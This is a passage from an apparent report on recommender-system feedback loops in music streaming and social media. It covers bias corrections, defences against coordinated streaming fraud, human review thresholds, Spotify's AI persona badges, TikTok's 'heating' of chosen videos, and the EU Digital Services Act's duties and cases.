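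The obscure song's total is unstable. There is an 11% chance that none of its 10 listeners responds, which gives a total of zero, and each response adds 100. Engineers often limit the weights to prevent such swings. A limit of 20 would make the estimate steadier but reduce the song's average total from 200 to 40, bringing back much of the bias. Weighting cannot correct the total for a song that the service never plays, because there are no logged responses to multiply.

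The correction also magnifies any false plays that get into the data. Three automated plays of the obscure song would add 300 to its total, more than all the hit's weighted plays. The weights make sense only for responses to exposures that the service chose. A play that a script started through search has no exposure propensity, so a well-designed system would exclude it.

### Penalising popularity

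A service can instead move popular items down the list after the recommender has made it. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, May 2026) tested whether such corrections last when the recommender keeps retraining on its own results. The study simulated 50 rounds on four datasets. In each round, every user picked one item from a list of 30 and rated it, and these ratings were added to the data for the next round.

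The researchers tried two corrections. xQuAD moves up items from the long tail, which here means everything outside the smallest group of popular items that accounts for 80% of interactions. Calibration tries to match the popularity of the recommended items to that of the items a user chose before. It measures the mismatch as

mismatch = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the share of a popularity group in the user's history and q is its share in the list. For a user whose history is 60% hits, a list with 90% hits has a mismatch of 0.31, and a list with 70% hits has one of only 0.02.

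On a dataset of film ratings, both methods reduced popularity bias through all 50 rounds, but the difference was notable only at high settings (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), which override much of the recommender's own ordering. On product reviews from Epinions, which had much less data per item, the effect was often small. Results for music reviews on Amazon were similar.

This is discouraging for music services. The film data had about 200 ratings per film, compared with 35 per item on Epinions and 12 per song on Amazon. New songs, which most need help, have even fewer plays.

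xQuAD often did more than calibration for long-tail items. One possible reason is that calibration uses the listener's history as its target, and after a few rounds that history includes the recommender's earlier choices. If they favoured hits, the target does too.

The simulated users picked from their lists at random, so they accepted an obscure item as readily as a popular one. Real listeners might skip more of the songs that a correction moves up. The simulation shows that a correction can survive retraining, but not whether people would enjoy the result.

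Penalising popularity also discards information about quality. In the earlier model, where one song was 10% more appealing than the other, the more appealing song eventually took nearly all plays when g was 1 but only 55% when g was 0.5. A service that weakens feedback this much is better protected against early luck and fraud but worse at finding the songs people like most.

### Penalising synchronised activity

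A more selective penalty applies only to items whose engagement looks coordinated. In CoSimRec, the simulation of coordinated accounts described earlier, Li and colleagues compared several changes to the ranking score. They measured how far each one cut the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots that went to the promoted items:

reduction = (share without defence − share with defence) / share without defence

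They tested each defence in six settings, with the popularity and feedback rankers on news, film and music data.

| Defence | What it acts on | Effect on the promoted items |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation penalty | Many accounts engaging with an item at about the same time | Smaller share in all six settings |
| Popularity penalty | Accumulated engagement | Varied widely |
| Similarity penalty | Items with near-duplicate content | Slightly larger share on average |
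| Diversity re-ranking | Lists with too little variety | Slightly larger share on average |
| Credibility penalty | The simulator's own risk label for each item | Reduction above 98% in several settings |

A more varied list can help a campaign, because it changes which items compete with the promoted ones without lowering the promoted items' scores. The popularity penalty was unreliable because it also applied to items that ordinary users had made popular.

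The synchronisation penalty was the best of the defences a real service might be able to use, but its benefit was sometimes modest. In the least favourable setting, the range of plausible reductions went as low as 8%.

All of these tests assume that the service can measure synchronisation without error. Even small errors matter, since a false-alarm rate of 1% was enough to make most flags wrong in the earlier detector example. The credibility penalty is even less realistic because it relies on knowing which items the campaign is promoting. The coordinated accounts also didn't change their behaviour in response to the penalty, though real ones probably would.

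The 98% reduction more than cancelled the campaign, leaving the promoted items rarer than they would have been in random lists. They made up 4% of the catalogue, so random lists would have given them about 4% of the slots, but after the reduction they had less than 2%. A band whose fans or rivals ran a campaign without its knowledge would therefore lose exposure it would have had anyway.

Synchronised listening is often innocent. When a famous singer releases an album at midnight, millions of people may play the same song within an hour. Li and colleagues recommend "graded friction, audit, or corroboration" instead of automatic suppression. They also want tests of such systems to compare errors between communities and to consider appeals.

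Friction can reduce a song's total plays by much more than it reduces the exposures from each play. Suppose a service responds to a suspicious pattern by halving the number of exposures that each play of a song brings. A loop gain of 0.8 falls to 0.4, and 1,000 seed plays lead to 667 more instead of 4,000. If the suspicion was wrong, the song has lost five-sixths of the further plays it would have gained. A song with a loop gain of 1.2 would drop to 0.6 and stop spreading, so a temporary measure could permanently end its chance of becoming a hit.

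### Do platforms gain from coordinated engagement?

A platform has less reason to pay for these defences if it profits from the traffic they suppress. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes a case in which coordination by real users benefits the platform. In the paper's survey of 100 people who use platforms with recommendations, 32 had deliberately engaged or avoided engaging with something to influence what others would see.

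In one mathematical model, most users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The recommender learns only the strongest patterns in a table of users' ratings. If everyone in a group rates the same items 1 and everything else 0, the strength of the group's pattern is √(users × items). A hundred users who like four popular items have a pattern of strength 20, while nine users who like four niche items have one of strength 6. If the recommender can't learn patterns weaker than 8, it doesn't learn the minority's taste and recommends popular items to them instead.

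Some users in the majority can correct this by rating a niche item higher than their own taste would justify. The increase must be large enough for the recommender to learn the minority's pattern, but not so large that it classifies these users as part of the minority. Fedorova and colleagues give conditions under which this improves some users' recommendations without making anyone else's worse.

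The platform gains too, whether it wants to recommend what people really like or to get as much engagement as possible. Its recommendations improve, and the organised users engage more than they otherwise would. The gain in engagement follows partly from how the platform's interest is defined in that case, as the sum of all recorded engagement, whether or not it reflects anyone's taste. Users who mean to protest against the algorithm may therefore give the platform no reason to change it.

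The researchers also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They added niche titles to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular young-adult books. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved considerably, and overall accuracy barely changed. A real campaign could hardly recruit such a large share of users.

In this model, the participants are real people, and the campaign helps the recommender learn the minority's real tastes. This does not imply that a platform gains from bots, which have no tastes and may promote songs nobody wants.

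Fraud also harms platforms, although under the pro rata system most of the money paid to fraudsters comes from other rights holders. Smith even paid for his bots' subscriptions. Spotify paid the music industry $10 billion in 2024. If 1% of that had gone to fraudsters, the loss would have been $100 million, and at 8% it would have been $800 million.

The indirect costs may be larger. Labels supply the catalogue and can demand action against fraud. Advertisers don't want to pay for messages that only bots hear, and listeners may leave if a service keeps playing them songs they skip. In the Music Lab experiment with inverted rankings, people downloaded fewer songs when false counts made unpopular songs look popular. In the Netflix experiment, newer recommenders moved viewing away from the biggest hits and viewing hours rose slightly, which is another reason to think a weaker loop need not hurt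 a service.

These costs give a service good reason to act against spam and obvious bots, as Spotify has done. It has much less reason to pursue a campaign that used a few thousand false plays to introduce real listeners to a song they enjoy, because it keeps those listeners and its revenue. The loss falls on the songs those listeners would otherwise have heard.

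## Human review and editorial control inside platforms

Platform staff can interrupt the feedback loop by choosing items themselves, approving an item before it reaches a larger audience, pausing its recommendation, changing what the ranker optimises, or deciding appeals. Each action affects a different step between one play and the next, and staff need different information to do each one well.

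| Power | Effect on the loop | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing items | An editor's judgement replaces past engagement as the reason for an exposure | What the song is like, who might enjoy it and where its plays came from |
| Approving wider distribution | Past a set audience size, engagement brings no further exposure until someone agrees | How people responded who did not seek the item out |
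| Pausing recommendation | New plays stop producing exposures | How fast the item is growing, what started the growth and what a delay would cost |
| Changing what the ranker optimises | Some kinds of engagement bring less exposure, for every item | How the change affects the whole catalogue |
| Deciding appeals | Restores a link that someone cut by mistake | The evidence for the first decision and the artist's reply |

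### Choosing songs and changing the formula

An editor can put a song with 200 plays next to a worldwide hit, which a ranker would rarely do. But editors use streaming data too. Spotify's global editorial team considered it alongside cultural impact and its own judgement when picking five Songs of Summer for 2026, according to The News International's *Ariana Grande beats Shakira and Yung Miami to top Spotify’s summer list* (2026). If false plays inflate that data, they can influence editors' choices as well.

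Spotify recently retired its Viral 50 charts, where some prominent AI-artist projects had appeared, and now steers users to its main charts and to Viral Hits, a playlist curated by editors. Radio Facts reports that established artists such as Justin Bieber and Nicki Minaj hold more of the top positions there than sudden breakthroughs do. A burst of plays, whether bought or real, is less likely to get a song onto a curated list.

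Changing what the ranker optimises affects every item at once, so nobody has to find the suspicious ones first. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, originally optimised mostly for the share of viewers who watched a clip to the end. It now uses a weighted score like X's, which also counts slower signs of interest, such as whether someone returns to a saved video (Pandaily's *Douyin’s Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025)). Imitating a returning viewer takes more work than writing a script that plays clips to the end. Douyin made the change because its videos had become longer and more varied, so any protection against false engagement is a side effect.

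*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, proposes a more radical change. It separates predicted thoughtful engagement, which it calls slow, from instant reactions, which it calls fast, and multiplies the two:

score = slow^0.75 × fast^0.25

Suppose one post has a slow score of 0.2 and a fast score of 0.8, and another has 0.5 for both. Adding the scores gives a tie. Under the formula, the first post gets 0.28 and the second gets 0.50, because many instant reactions can no longer make up for a lack of thoughtful ones.

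The study found that this reduces the amplification of instant reactions but doesn't specifically target false claims. Posts carrying a correction from other users relied less on instant reactions than similar posts without one, so the formula would demote them slightly less. To target false claims, the ranker would need information about the claims themselves. A music service could face a similar limit if it gave more weight to saves and searches than to plays, because a fan club can organise saves and searches too.

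### How much people can review

A reach threshold is a level of audience size or growth at which an item goes to a person for review. Snapchat uses one on Spotlight, its feed of public videos. Software checks each video before recommending it. Once a video has gained a certain number of views, human moderators review it before it can reach a large audience, according to Snap (2026). TikTok describes a looser arrangement, in which its automated systems may send videos with many views to moderators. Both companies' moderators check videos against content rules, which is different from checking whether the views are genuine.

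The amount of review work depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a music service receives 75,000 tracks a day, about the number of fully AI-generated tracks Deezer was receiving daily in June 2026. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 3,750 hours, a day's work for about 470 people. If only 0.1% of tracks cross the threshold, one person can review those 75 tracks in under four hours.

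Reviewing everything would cost about $41 million a year at an assumed $30 an hour, only 0.4% of the $10 billion that Spotify paid the music industry in 2024. But most of that money would be spent on songs that hardly anyone plays, and a reviewer can't tell from three minutes of listening whether a song's plays came from people. If a reviewer spends half an hour checking the accounts and playlists behind each of the 75 songs, the work takes 37.5 hours a day, enough for about five people.

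A lower threshold lets reviewers step in earlier but sends them many more songs. In Barabási and Albert's model, described earlier, songs with twice as many plays are about one-eighth as common, so halving the threshold roughly quadruples the number of songs above it. If a song's plays double every six hours, that fourfold increase in work brings its review forward by only six hours. Bringing it forward by a day would require 256 times as many reviews, or 960 hours of work a day instead of 3.75. Real catalogues won't follow the model exactly, but early review is likely to take a lot of work wherever a few items have most of the plays.

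Platforms can share some of the review work with people outside the company. According to *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music* (Bushey, 2026), Spotify's Artist Profile Protection lets artists approve or reject releases that would appear under their names, and only approved releases count towards their statistics and reach recommendations. This scales well because each artist has only a few releases to check. It works against impostors but not against artists who buy plays, since they will approve their own songs.

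### What happens while an item waits

If an item's plays double every six hours, they grow 16-fold during one day in the queue. The table shows a song that crosses the threshold with 10,000 plays.

| Time in the queue | Plays when the review begins |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 6 hours | 20,000 |
| 12 hours | 40,000 |
| 1 day | 160,000 |
| 2 days | 2,560,000 |

After one day, the song has 160,000 plays, 150,000 of them since it was due for review. Few songs could keep growing at this rate for two days, but those that can are the ones a reviewer most needs to see.

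The order of the queue therefore matters as much as its length. If reviewers start with the largest audiences, they will reach a song with a steady million plays before a smaller song that is growing fast, although a few hours' delay makes little difference to the steady one. Sorting by the number of plays expected during the wait would put the fast-growing song first. An operator could also clog the queue by pushing 1,000 throwaway songs over the threshold. This would add 50 hours of listening, though the operator would have to supply enough plays for each song.

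Research on Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write and rate on X, has measured how much delay weakens an intervention. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated that a note reduced reposts of a post by about 46% after it appeared, but by less than 12% over the post's whole life, because much of the spread had already happened. Only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, because too few contributors rate the notes, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). A note persuades readers and doesn't directly stop a recommender, so these percentages don't carry over to paused songs, but a reviewer who acts late would also miss much of the spread.

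A service can limit an item's growth before a reviewer reaches a decision. In the earlier loop-gain example, permanently halving the exposures that each play brings cuts the 4,000 further plays to about 667. If a reviewer clears the song and the service restores full exposure, the number of plays lost depends on how long the slowdown lasted.

| Rounds at half exposure | Further plays from a seed of 1,000 |
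|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 880 |
| All | 667 |

Halving exposure for even one round halves the further plays of a song that has nothing wrong with it. The slowdown does more good when a song is growing explosively. Suppose a song has just received 1,000 plays in six hours, that the number doubles every six-hour round, and that all plays come from recommendation. At full exposure, the song gets another 30,000 plays over the next day. At half exposure, it gets 4,000, because each round brings 1,000 plays again. The slowdown gives a reviewer a day to look into the song without stopping its recommendation altogether.

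### Proposals to pause fast-spreading posts

In *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* (2020), Simpson and Conner proposed a "circuit breaker" for social media, named after the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast. Platforms would stop amplifying fast-spreading posts that showed signs of misinformation until staff had checked them.

Later proposals also call for checks before amplification but differ on what should trigger them. In 2025 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, proposed that platforms should not recommend material that may be illegal until someone has reviewed it. In June 2026 it added crisis measures to its codes of practice, telling platforms to have protocols for sudden spikes in illegal content (*Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis*, 2026). *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) describes an "Evidence-Before-Amplify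 Gate" to keep tampered footage from going viral. It warns that triggers based on keywords or spikes might lock harmless videos, such as a cooking clip that mentions fire, and suggests using an AI classifier to release them.

Facebook's best-known pause came in October 2020, when it reduced the distribution of a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, son of the presidential candidate Joe Biden, while it waited for fact-checkers to respond. The story appeared less than three weeks before the election, so Facebook could not make up for the lost exposure afterwards. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee in August 2024 that the company should not have reduced the story's distribution, and that it no longer demotes posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

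A song is rarely as urgent or as harmful as political news can be. There is less reason to pause recommendations of a song, since a false hit mostly loses other musicians money and wastes a few minutes of listeners' time. There is also less reason to object to a pause, because few people would suspect a music service of censoring political news.

### Spotify's review of AI personas

Spotify now runs a large human review with a reach threshold, but it covers who an artist appears to be, not how the artist got an audience. Under the AI Persona policy, announced on 11 August 2026, staff look for profiles whose public identity is a photorealistic AI-generated human. Stereogum reports that Spotify had put badges on thousands of profiles by 20 October.

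Spotify's review starts with artists above certain audience thresholds, which the company says keeps the number of profiles manageable and allows thorough reviews. It still expects the labels to cover the vast majority of profiles that people visit. According to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*, accounts with larger audiences get priority in the queue, and human reviewers work alongside detection tools. Sorting by audience size makes more sense here than it would for suspicious plays, which can double within hours.

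Spotify has not disclosed the thresholds or the size of the team. Wieduwilt, in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, reports that artists need 10,000 monthly listeners and 1,000 followers to enter the queue for Spotify's separate Verified by Spotify badge, which marks real artists. If the persona thresholds are similar and the queue was short, The Velvet Sundown would have come up for review long before it reached 300,000 monthly listeners.

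The AI artist Sienna Rose became popular before Spotify had a policy of labelling such artists. According to Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*, Rose released ten albums between September and December 2025 and had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 before people questioned whether the singer was real.

The badge has two versions. "AI Persona" means that the artist disclosed being one, and "Likely AI Persona" means that Spotify's reviewers judged the artist likely to be one. As described earlier, Spotify excludes artists with either version from recommendations by default, except for listeners who follow them.

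This exception appears hard to exploit with bots. A bot that follows a badged artist may get recommendations for that artist's music, but its follow does not cause the music to be recommended to anyone else. As PPC Land (2026) puts it, an AI persona "has to be found before it can be recommended". Listeners can still add the songs to their public playlists, which is how The Velvet Sundown got part of its early traffic.

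Whether an artist gets Spotify's AI persona badge depends entirely on the profile. According to Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), real people, stage names and characters that don't look photorealistic are exempt, even if they make all their music with AI. A badged artist's music may be wholly human-made, according to Spotify's *AI Persona Badging*. The table shows how the policy applies to three artists and excludes Spotify's separate systems for detecting spam and artificial streams.

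| Artist | If the plays are genuine | If someone bought the plays |
|---|---|---|
| Real band | Eligible for recommendation | Eligible for recommendation |
| AI-generated singer with a lifelike face | Excluded by default | Excluded by default |
| AI-generated music under a cartoon mascot | Eligible for recommendation | Eligible for recommendation |

Both columns are the same in every row. The policy can therefore stop a feedback loop for a badged artist without protecting against false traffic to other songs. An operator could also avoid the policy by replacing a lifelike portrait with a drawing.

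It is easier to decide whether a face belongs to a real person than to trace the source of a million plays, which is probably why Spotify could introduce this review first. Some cases will still be difficult, such as PPC Land's examples of a real performer who uses synthetic pictures and a producer who invents a singer but records a human voice. Wieduwilt argues that reviewers of the Verified badge are already inconsistent. The evidence is that they approved a profile called angelbaby but not ai.mogen, a voice clone of the singer Imogen Heap made with her consent, though one pair of profiles can't show how common such inconsistencies are.

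Spotify also plans to let listeners report suspected personas to the review team. A hostile fan club could use this to send hundreds of complaints about a real singer. Snap's rules against similar abuse of its own reporting system allow it to give repetitive reports lower priority. If someone often submits unfounded reports, Snap can also stop reviewing their reports for up to a year after a warning.

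### Appeals

Spotify notifies an artist who gets a "Likely AI Persona" badge, and the artist can confirm the badge or appeal. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision and may review the profile again if the artist later changes the name, picture or biography. PPC Land notes that Spotify has not published the standard for an appeal or said how long one takes, or whether and when a successful appeal restores recommendations.

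Even when an appeal succeeds, a short delay could greatly reduce a song's audience. In the earlier example of a new release whose loop gain falls every week, a seed of 1,000 plays leads to about 7,300 more. If a reviewer wrongly excludes the song at release and reverses the decision two weeks later, the loop gain has fallen from 1.6 to 0.9 by the time the seed plays begin to count. They then lead to only about 2,000 more plays, nearly three-quarters fewer than if the song had never been excluded.

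A service could compensate by giving the song extra exposures after a successful appeal. It would have to estimate how many the song had missed, which is also what makes it hard to return plays lost to a fraudulent rival.

Appeals reveal mistakes only when someone complains. A band that seldom opens its Spotify account may never notice the notification, and listeners who would have liked its songs can't appeal on its behalf. To learn how often its reviewers are wrong, a platform needs to recheck a random sample of all decisions, including undisputed ones. Snap says that people typically decide appeals, sometimes with the help of automation. Someone who did not make the first decision would be a better check on it than the person who did.

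### Facebook without its editors

Facebook's Trending list showed users which news topics were popular. Software proposed the topics, and contractors with journalistic training, called curators, approved them and wrote short descriptions. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported a former curator's claim that colleagues kept out stories of interest to conservatives. Facebook investigated and found that curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, though it could not rule out isolated cases of bias.

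That August, Facebook dismissed the contractors and left most of the work to software, though staff still checked topics. Within days, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook said the topic had qualified because enough articles covered it. This was evidence that the story was widespread, but the remaining reviewers needed to know whether it was true.

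For *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* (Dewey, 2016), the Washington Post tracked the topics that Facebook's Trending feature showed to four accounts on working days between 31 August and 22 September. It found five clearly fake stories and three seriously inaccurate ones. The Post had no matching count from before the editors left, so the audit can't show how much their removal contributed. Facebook closed Trending in 2018.

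### Manual promotion at TikTok

Staff can also start a feedback loop. *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (Baker-White, Forbes, 2023) reported, based on internal documents, that TikTok employees could push chosen videos into people's For You feeds until they reached a set number of views. According to one document, these "heated" videos accounted for about 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok said that only a few people could approve promotion in the United States, and that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds there. TikTok's figure is a share of videos rather than views, and a few videos can get many views.

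An employee who can guarantee an item exposure can raise its popularity, as click farms try to do for their customers. Suppose a music service guaranteed a song a million exposures and 20% of them led to plays. With a loop gain of 0.8, meaning that each play leads to an average of 0.8 more, those 200,000 plays would lead to another 800,000 after the promotion had ended.

Forbes reported that TikTok had used heating, in which staff promote chosen videos, to attract influencers and brands, whose view counts then looked organic. Some employees had also heated their own videos or those of people close to them. In one case, this brought an account more than three million views. As a safeguard, TikTok limited how many people could approve a promotion. That makes abuse less likely and easier to trace, but viewers still can't tell which videos staff have promoted unless the company labels them.

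### Are editorial playlists losing influence?

Spotify's editorial playlists appear to matter less than they did when Aguiar and Waldfogel measured their effect in 2016 and 2017, but the figures are less reliable than headlines suggest. Digimuziek's *Waarom Spotify-playlists luisteraars verliezen* (2026) ("Why Spotify playlists are losing listeners") summarises a report that RapCaviar, the leading hip-hop playlist, had lost 2.6% of its followers and 30–50% of its listeners. The report attributes the losses mainly to Spotify's removal of fake accounts. Operators often make fake accounts follow large playlists so that the accounts look real, and deleting them reduces the playlists' totals.

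The larger figure may be much older. The Space Lab's *Spotify’s Curated Playlists Are Declining in Influence* (January 2024) quoted a Bloomberg report that employees of major labels had seen streams from RapCaviar fall by 30–50%. If this is the same figure, it describes what a few people at labels saw in 2023 or earlier, so a clean-up that Spotify announced in September 2025 can't explain it. Bloomberg's explanation, that Spotify had shifted its emphasis from curators towards algorithmic recommendation, is more natural. Spotify had also laid off members of its playlist teams in 2023.

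Listeners now have more alternatives. Third-party playlists have grown by 70% since January 2023, according to Digimuziek. *The Algorithm Ate the Playlist (And Nobody Asked What Comes Next)*, by lukeybyatt, describes how Amazon Music, Spotify and YouTube Music all introduced playlists that use AI between September 2025 and February 2026.

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that a typical stay on Today's Top Hits added 19.4 million streams. If that playlist had lost the same 30–50% as RapCaviar, a stay would now add roughly 10 to 14 million. This is speculative, since the figures come from different playlists, but even 10 million streams is far more than most songs ever get. Editors probably have much less influence over listening as a whole than they once did, but still a great deal over the few songs they choose.

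Editors don't always use their control to reduce the lead of items that are already popular. Chartmetric's *Pop's Slump Continues Into 2026 as Global Charts Remain Stagnant* mentions evergreen editorial playlists such as Today's Top Hits when explaining why old tracks stay on streaming charts for so long. An editor who keeps a song on a playlist because it still gets plays is doing much the same thing as an algorithm that ranks by popularity.

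### Where human judgement fails

Reviewers may see only numbers that bots have inflated. Suppose bots play a song 1,000 times and finish it every time, while ordinary listeners finish only 10 of the 200 plays that the service recommended. An editor who sees the overall completion rate of 84% will think the song is a hit, but the rate among recommended plays is 5%. Showing reviewers only how listeners responded to plays that the service recommended, preferably at random, would remove most of the distortion. Reviewers would also need to know which accounts and playlists supplied the first plays.

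Favouritism is harder to measure. Chartmetric logged 29,539 releases a day in 2025, so an editor who fills a 50-song playlist once a week has more than 200,000 new releases to choose from. No one can listen to them all, so it is easy to rely on familiar names and contacts. The established artists at the top of Viral Hits may be there because editors favour them, or because listeners like them. The work by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen described earlier suggests the opposite of favouritism towards established names, since Spotify's editors promoted new songs from independent labels more than the songs' later success justified.

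Spotify lets any artist pitch an unreleased song to its editors, which helps artists without contacts get considered. Hiding the artist's name during a first listen would help further. Editors would still recognise famous voices, though, and they would lose information they legitimately use, such as whether the artist is about to tour.

Editors who influence what becomes popular can sell that influence. Spotify says nobody can buy a place on its editorial playlists, but money can influence selection in less obvious ways, and paid promotion has already led to lawsuits. A company can also trade exposure for business relationships without any employee taking a bribe, as TikTok's heating tool shows. Limiting who can promote items and logging the reason for each promotion would expose an employee who helps a friend. Neither measure would restrain a company that chooses to favour its partners,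 because the company controls the log.

Pauses will sometimes suppress real surges. A song can take off overnight because it was in a television series, and a reviewer who sees only a steep curve might mistake it for a bot campaign. Halving exposure instead of stopping it reduces the harm from such a mistake. A time limit also helps, because recommendation then resumes automatically unless a reviewer finds a problem. But a bot operator could fill the queue with throwaway songs and wait for the limit to pass, so a time limit works best when reviewers see the fastest-growing items first.

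Finally, reviewers may approve whatever the software proposes. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined studies of clinicians who used decision-support software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A moderator with three minutes per song and a red warning on the screen may well be more likely than a doctor to accept the software's advice.

Only 48% of the plays flagged by the detector in the previous section were automated. If flags on songs were no more accurate, a reviewer who confirmed every one would be wrong more than half the time. The same habit is harder to notice with an excellent detector. If 95% of flags are correct, a reviewer who confirms them all is right 95% of the time without reviewing anything.

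A platform can test whether reviewers are adding anything by including songs whose status it already knows, among them genuine songs with a false warning attached. It can also ask reviewers for a judgement before showing them the software's. Both methods take time away from real cases. If one item in ten is a test, the person who could review 75 songs in under four hours needs about 25 minutes more. This is worth the time because it helps the platform learn whether the other reviews are reliable.

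## Audits and legal duties from outside the platform

A platform that tests its own reviewers can keep the results private, but regulators, courts and researchers can sometimes make it disclose them. Regulators can sometimes also make it change the recommender. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes some of the most detailed duties of this kind, but its strictest rules do not cover the main music streaming services.

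### What the Digital Services Act requires

The table summarises the duties in the text published by the Council of the EU and shows which part of the feedback loop each one affects.

| Duty | What the platform must do | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 27) | State the main criteria behind its recommendations and why they matter | None directly, but users learn roughly how ranking works |
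| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Study each year how its recommender contributes to certain risks | None directly, but it should cover every step from false plays to wider exposure |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | Reduce those risks effectively, for example by changing the recommender | Could change any step |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Pay an outside organisation to check its compliance each year | None directly, but it tests the other measures |
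| Non-profiling option (Article 38) | Offer a version of each recommender that does not profile the user | Changes retrieval and ranking for users who choose it |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | None directly, but it can show how engagement becomes exposure |

Article 27 applies to online platforms in general. The other duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large.

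Article 27 requires platforms to give reasons for how they weight ranking signals, but not to disclose the numerical weights. X could comply by explaining that copying a link counts for more than a like, without revealing that it counts 28 times as much.

The risk assessment is the legal duty that comes closest to covering false popularity. Platforms must examine how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service" affects each risk. But the duty covers risks to such things as elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, as well as the spread of illegal content, and a mediocre song that bots made popular does not fit easily among them. The list of fundamental rights is not exhaustive, so a musician who lost royalties to the song could try to argue that the platform had put one at risk, but a similar argument about an election would be much easier to make.

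The non-profiling option could strengthen the loop. A platform can satisfy Article 38 with a popularity chart, which needs no information about the user. In the Netflix model described earlier, showing everyone the most popular titles made viewing much more concentrated by one measure, and in the CoSimRec music simulation, popularity ranking gave coordinated accounts more exposure than the personalised ranker did. A random or newest-first list would avoid the increase in concentration, but few people would want to use it for long.

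Auditors must be independent. They cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the year before it, audit the platform for more than ten years running, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the platform has a month to adopt the auditors' recommendations or explain why it won't.

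Researchers apply for access to platform data through a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A platform has 15 days to object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. Regulators have stronger powers. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission can order a platform to open its databases and algorithms and explain them.

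### Why music services mostly escape

The European Commission's list of very large services, updated on 6 November 2026, includes YouTube, with 416.6 million monthly users in the EU, and TikTok, with 135.9 million. Both greatly influence which songs people hear. The list does not include Spotify, Apple Music or Deezer. Apple and Amazon are listed for their shops, not their music services.

Spotify is not on the EU's list of very large online platforms, although it had about 600 million monthly users worldwide at the end of 2023. Spotify's *Information on monthly active recipients in the EU under the DSA* gives a figure of fewer than 45 million, the threshold for the list, for the six months to February 2024, "as defined by the DSA". That definition probably explains the gap. In comments on the draft law, Spotify (2022) asked that, on services offering both user-generated and other content,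 the duties apply only to the user-generated content. If Spotify counts only people who use such content, listeners who play only licensed music would be left out.

Spotify publishes the transparency report that the DSA requires of smaller services too. But the EU's rules for very large platforms do not require it to commission a yearly audit of its recommender or to let approved researchers study how bot plays affect Discover Weekly.

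### The Commission's cases

The Commission has several cases about recommenders, most of them against TikTok. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still contest.

| Platform | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Election risks after the Romanian vote | Opened December 2024, still collecting evidence in October 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
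| TikTok | Protection of minors, including recommending their videos to strangers | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| X | Its recommender, alongside the chatbot Grok | Investigation announced January 2026 |

The Romanian case is the most relevant to false popularity. The Commission opened it shortly after the court annulled the vote, and said it would examine whether TikTok had dealt with the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) ("The European Commission investigates TikTok over Romania's elections") describes the same investigation, though it reads like news of a new one. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that the Commission was requesting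 a large amount of information from TikTok and that other elections could supply further evidence. TikTok has reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

The November finding concerns a different loop, in which what a person watches determines what they see next. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed can harm people by repeatedly showing them videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the finding EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They said that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did not work and that tapping "not interested" lost its effect after a while. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate",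 according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and less on how long they watch. This might help a person get out of a run of sad videos, but it would protect less well against faked popularity, because a bot can tap a button as easily as it can play a video.

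The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Because platforms already combine engagement with other signals, the word "solely" might let a company comply without changing much.

### China and the United Kingdom

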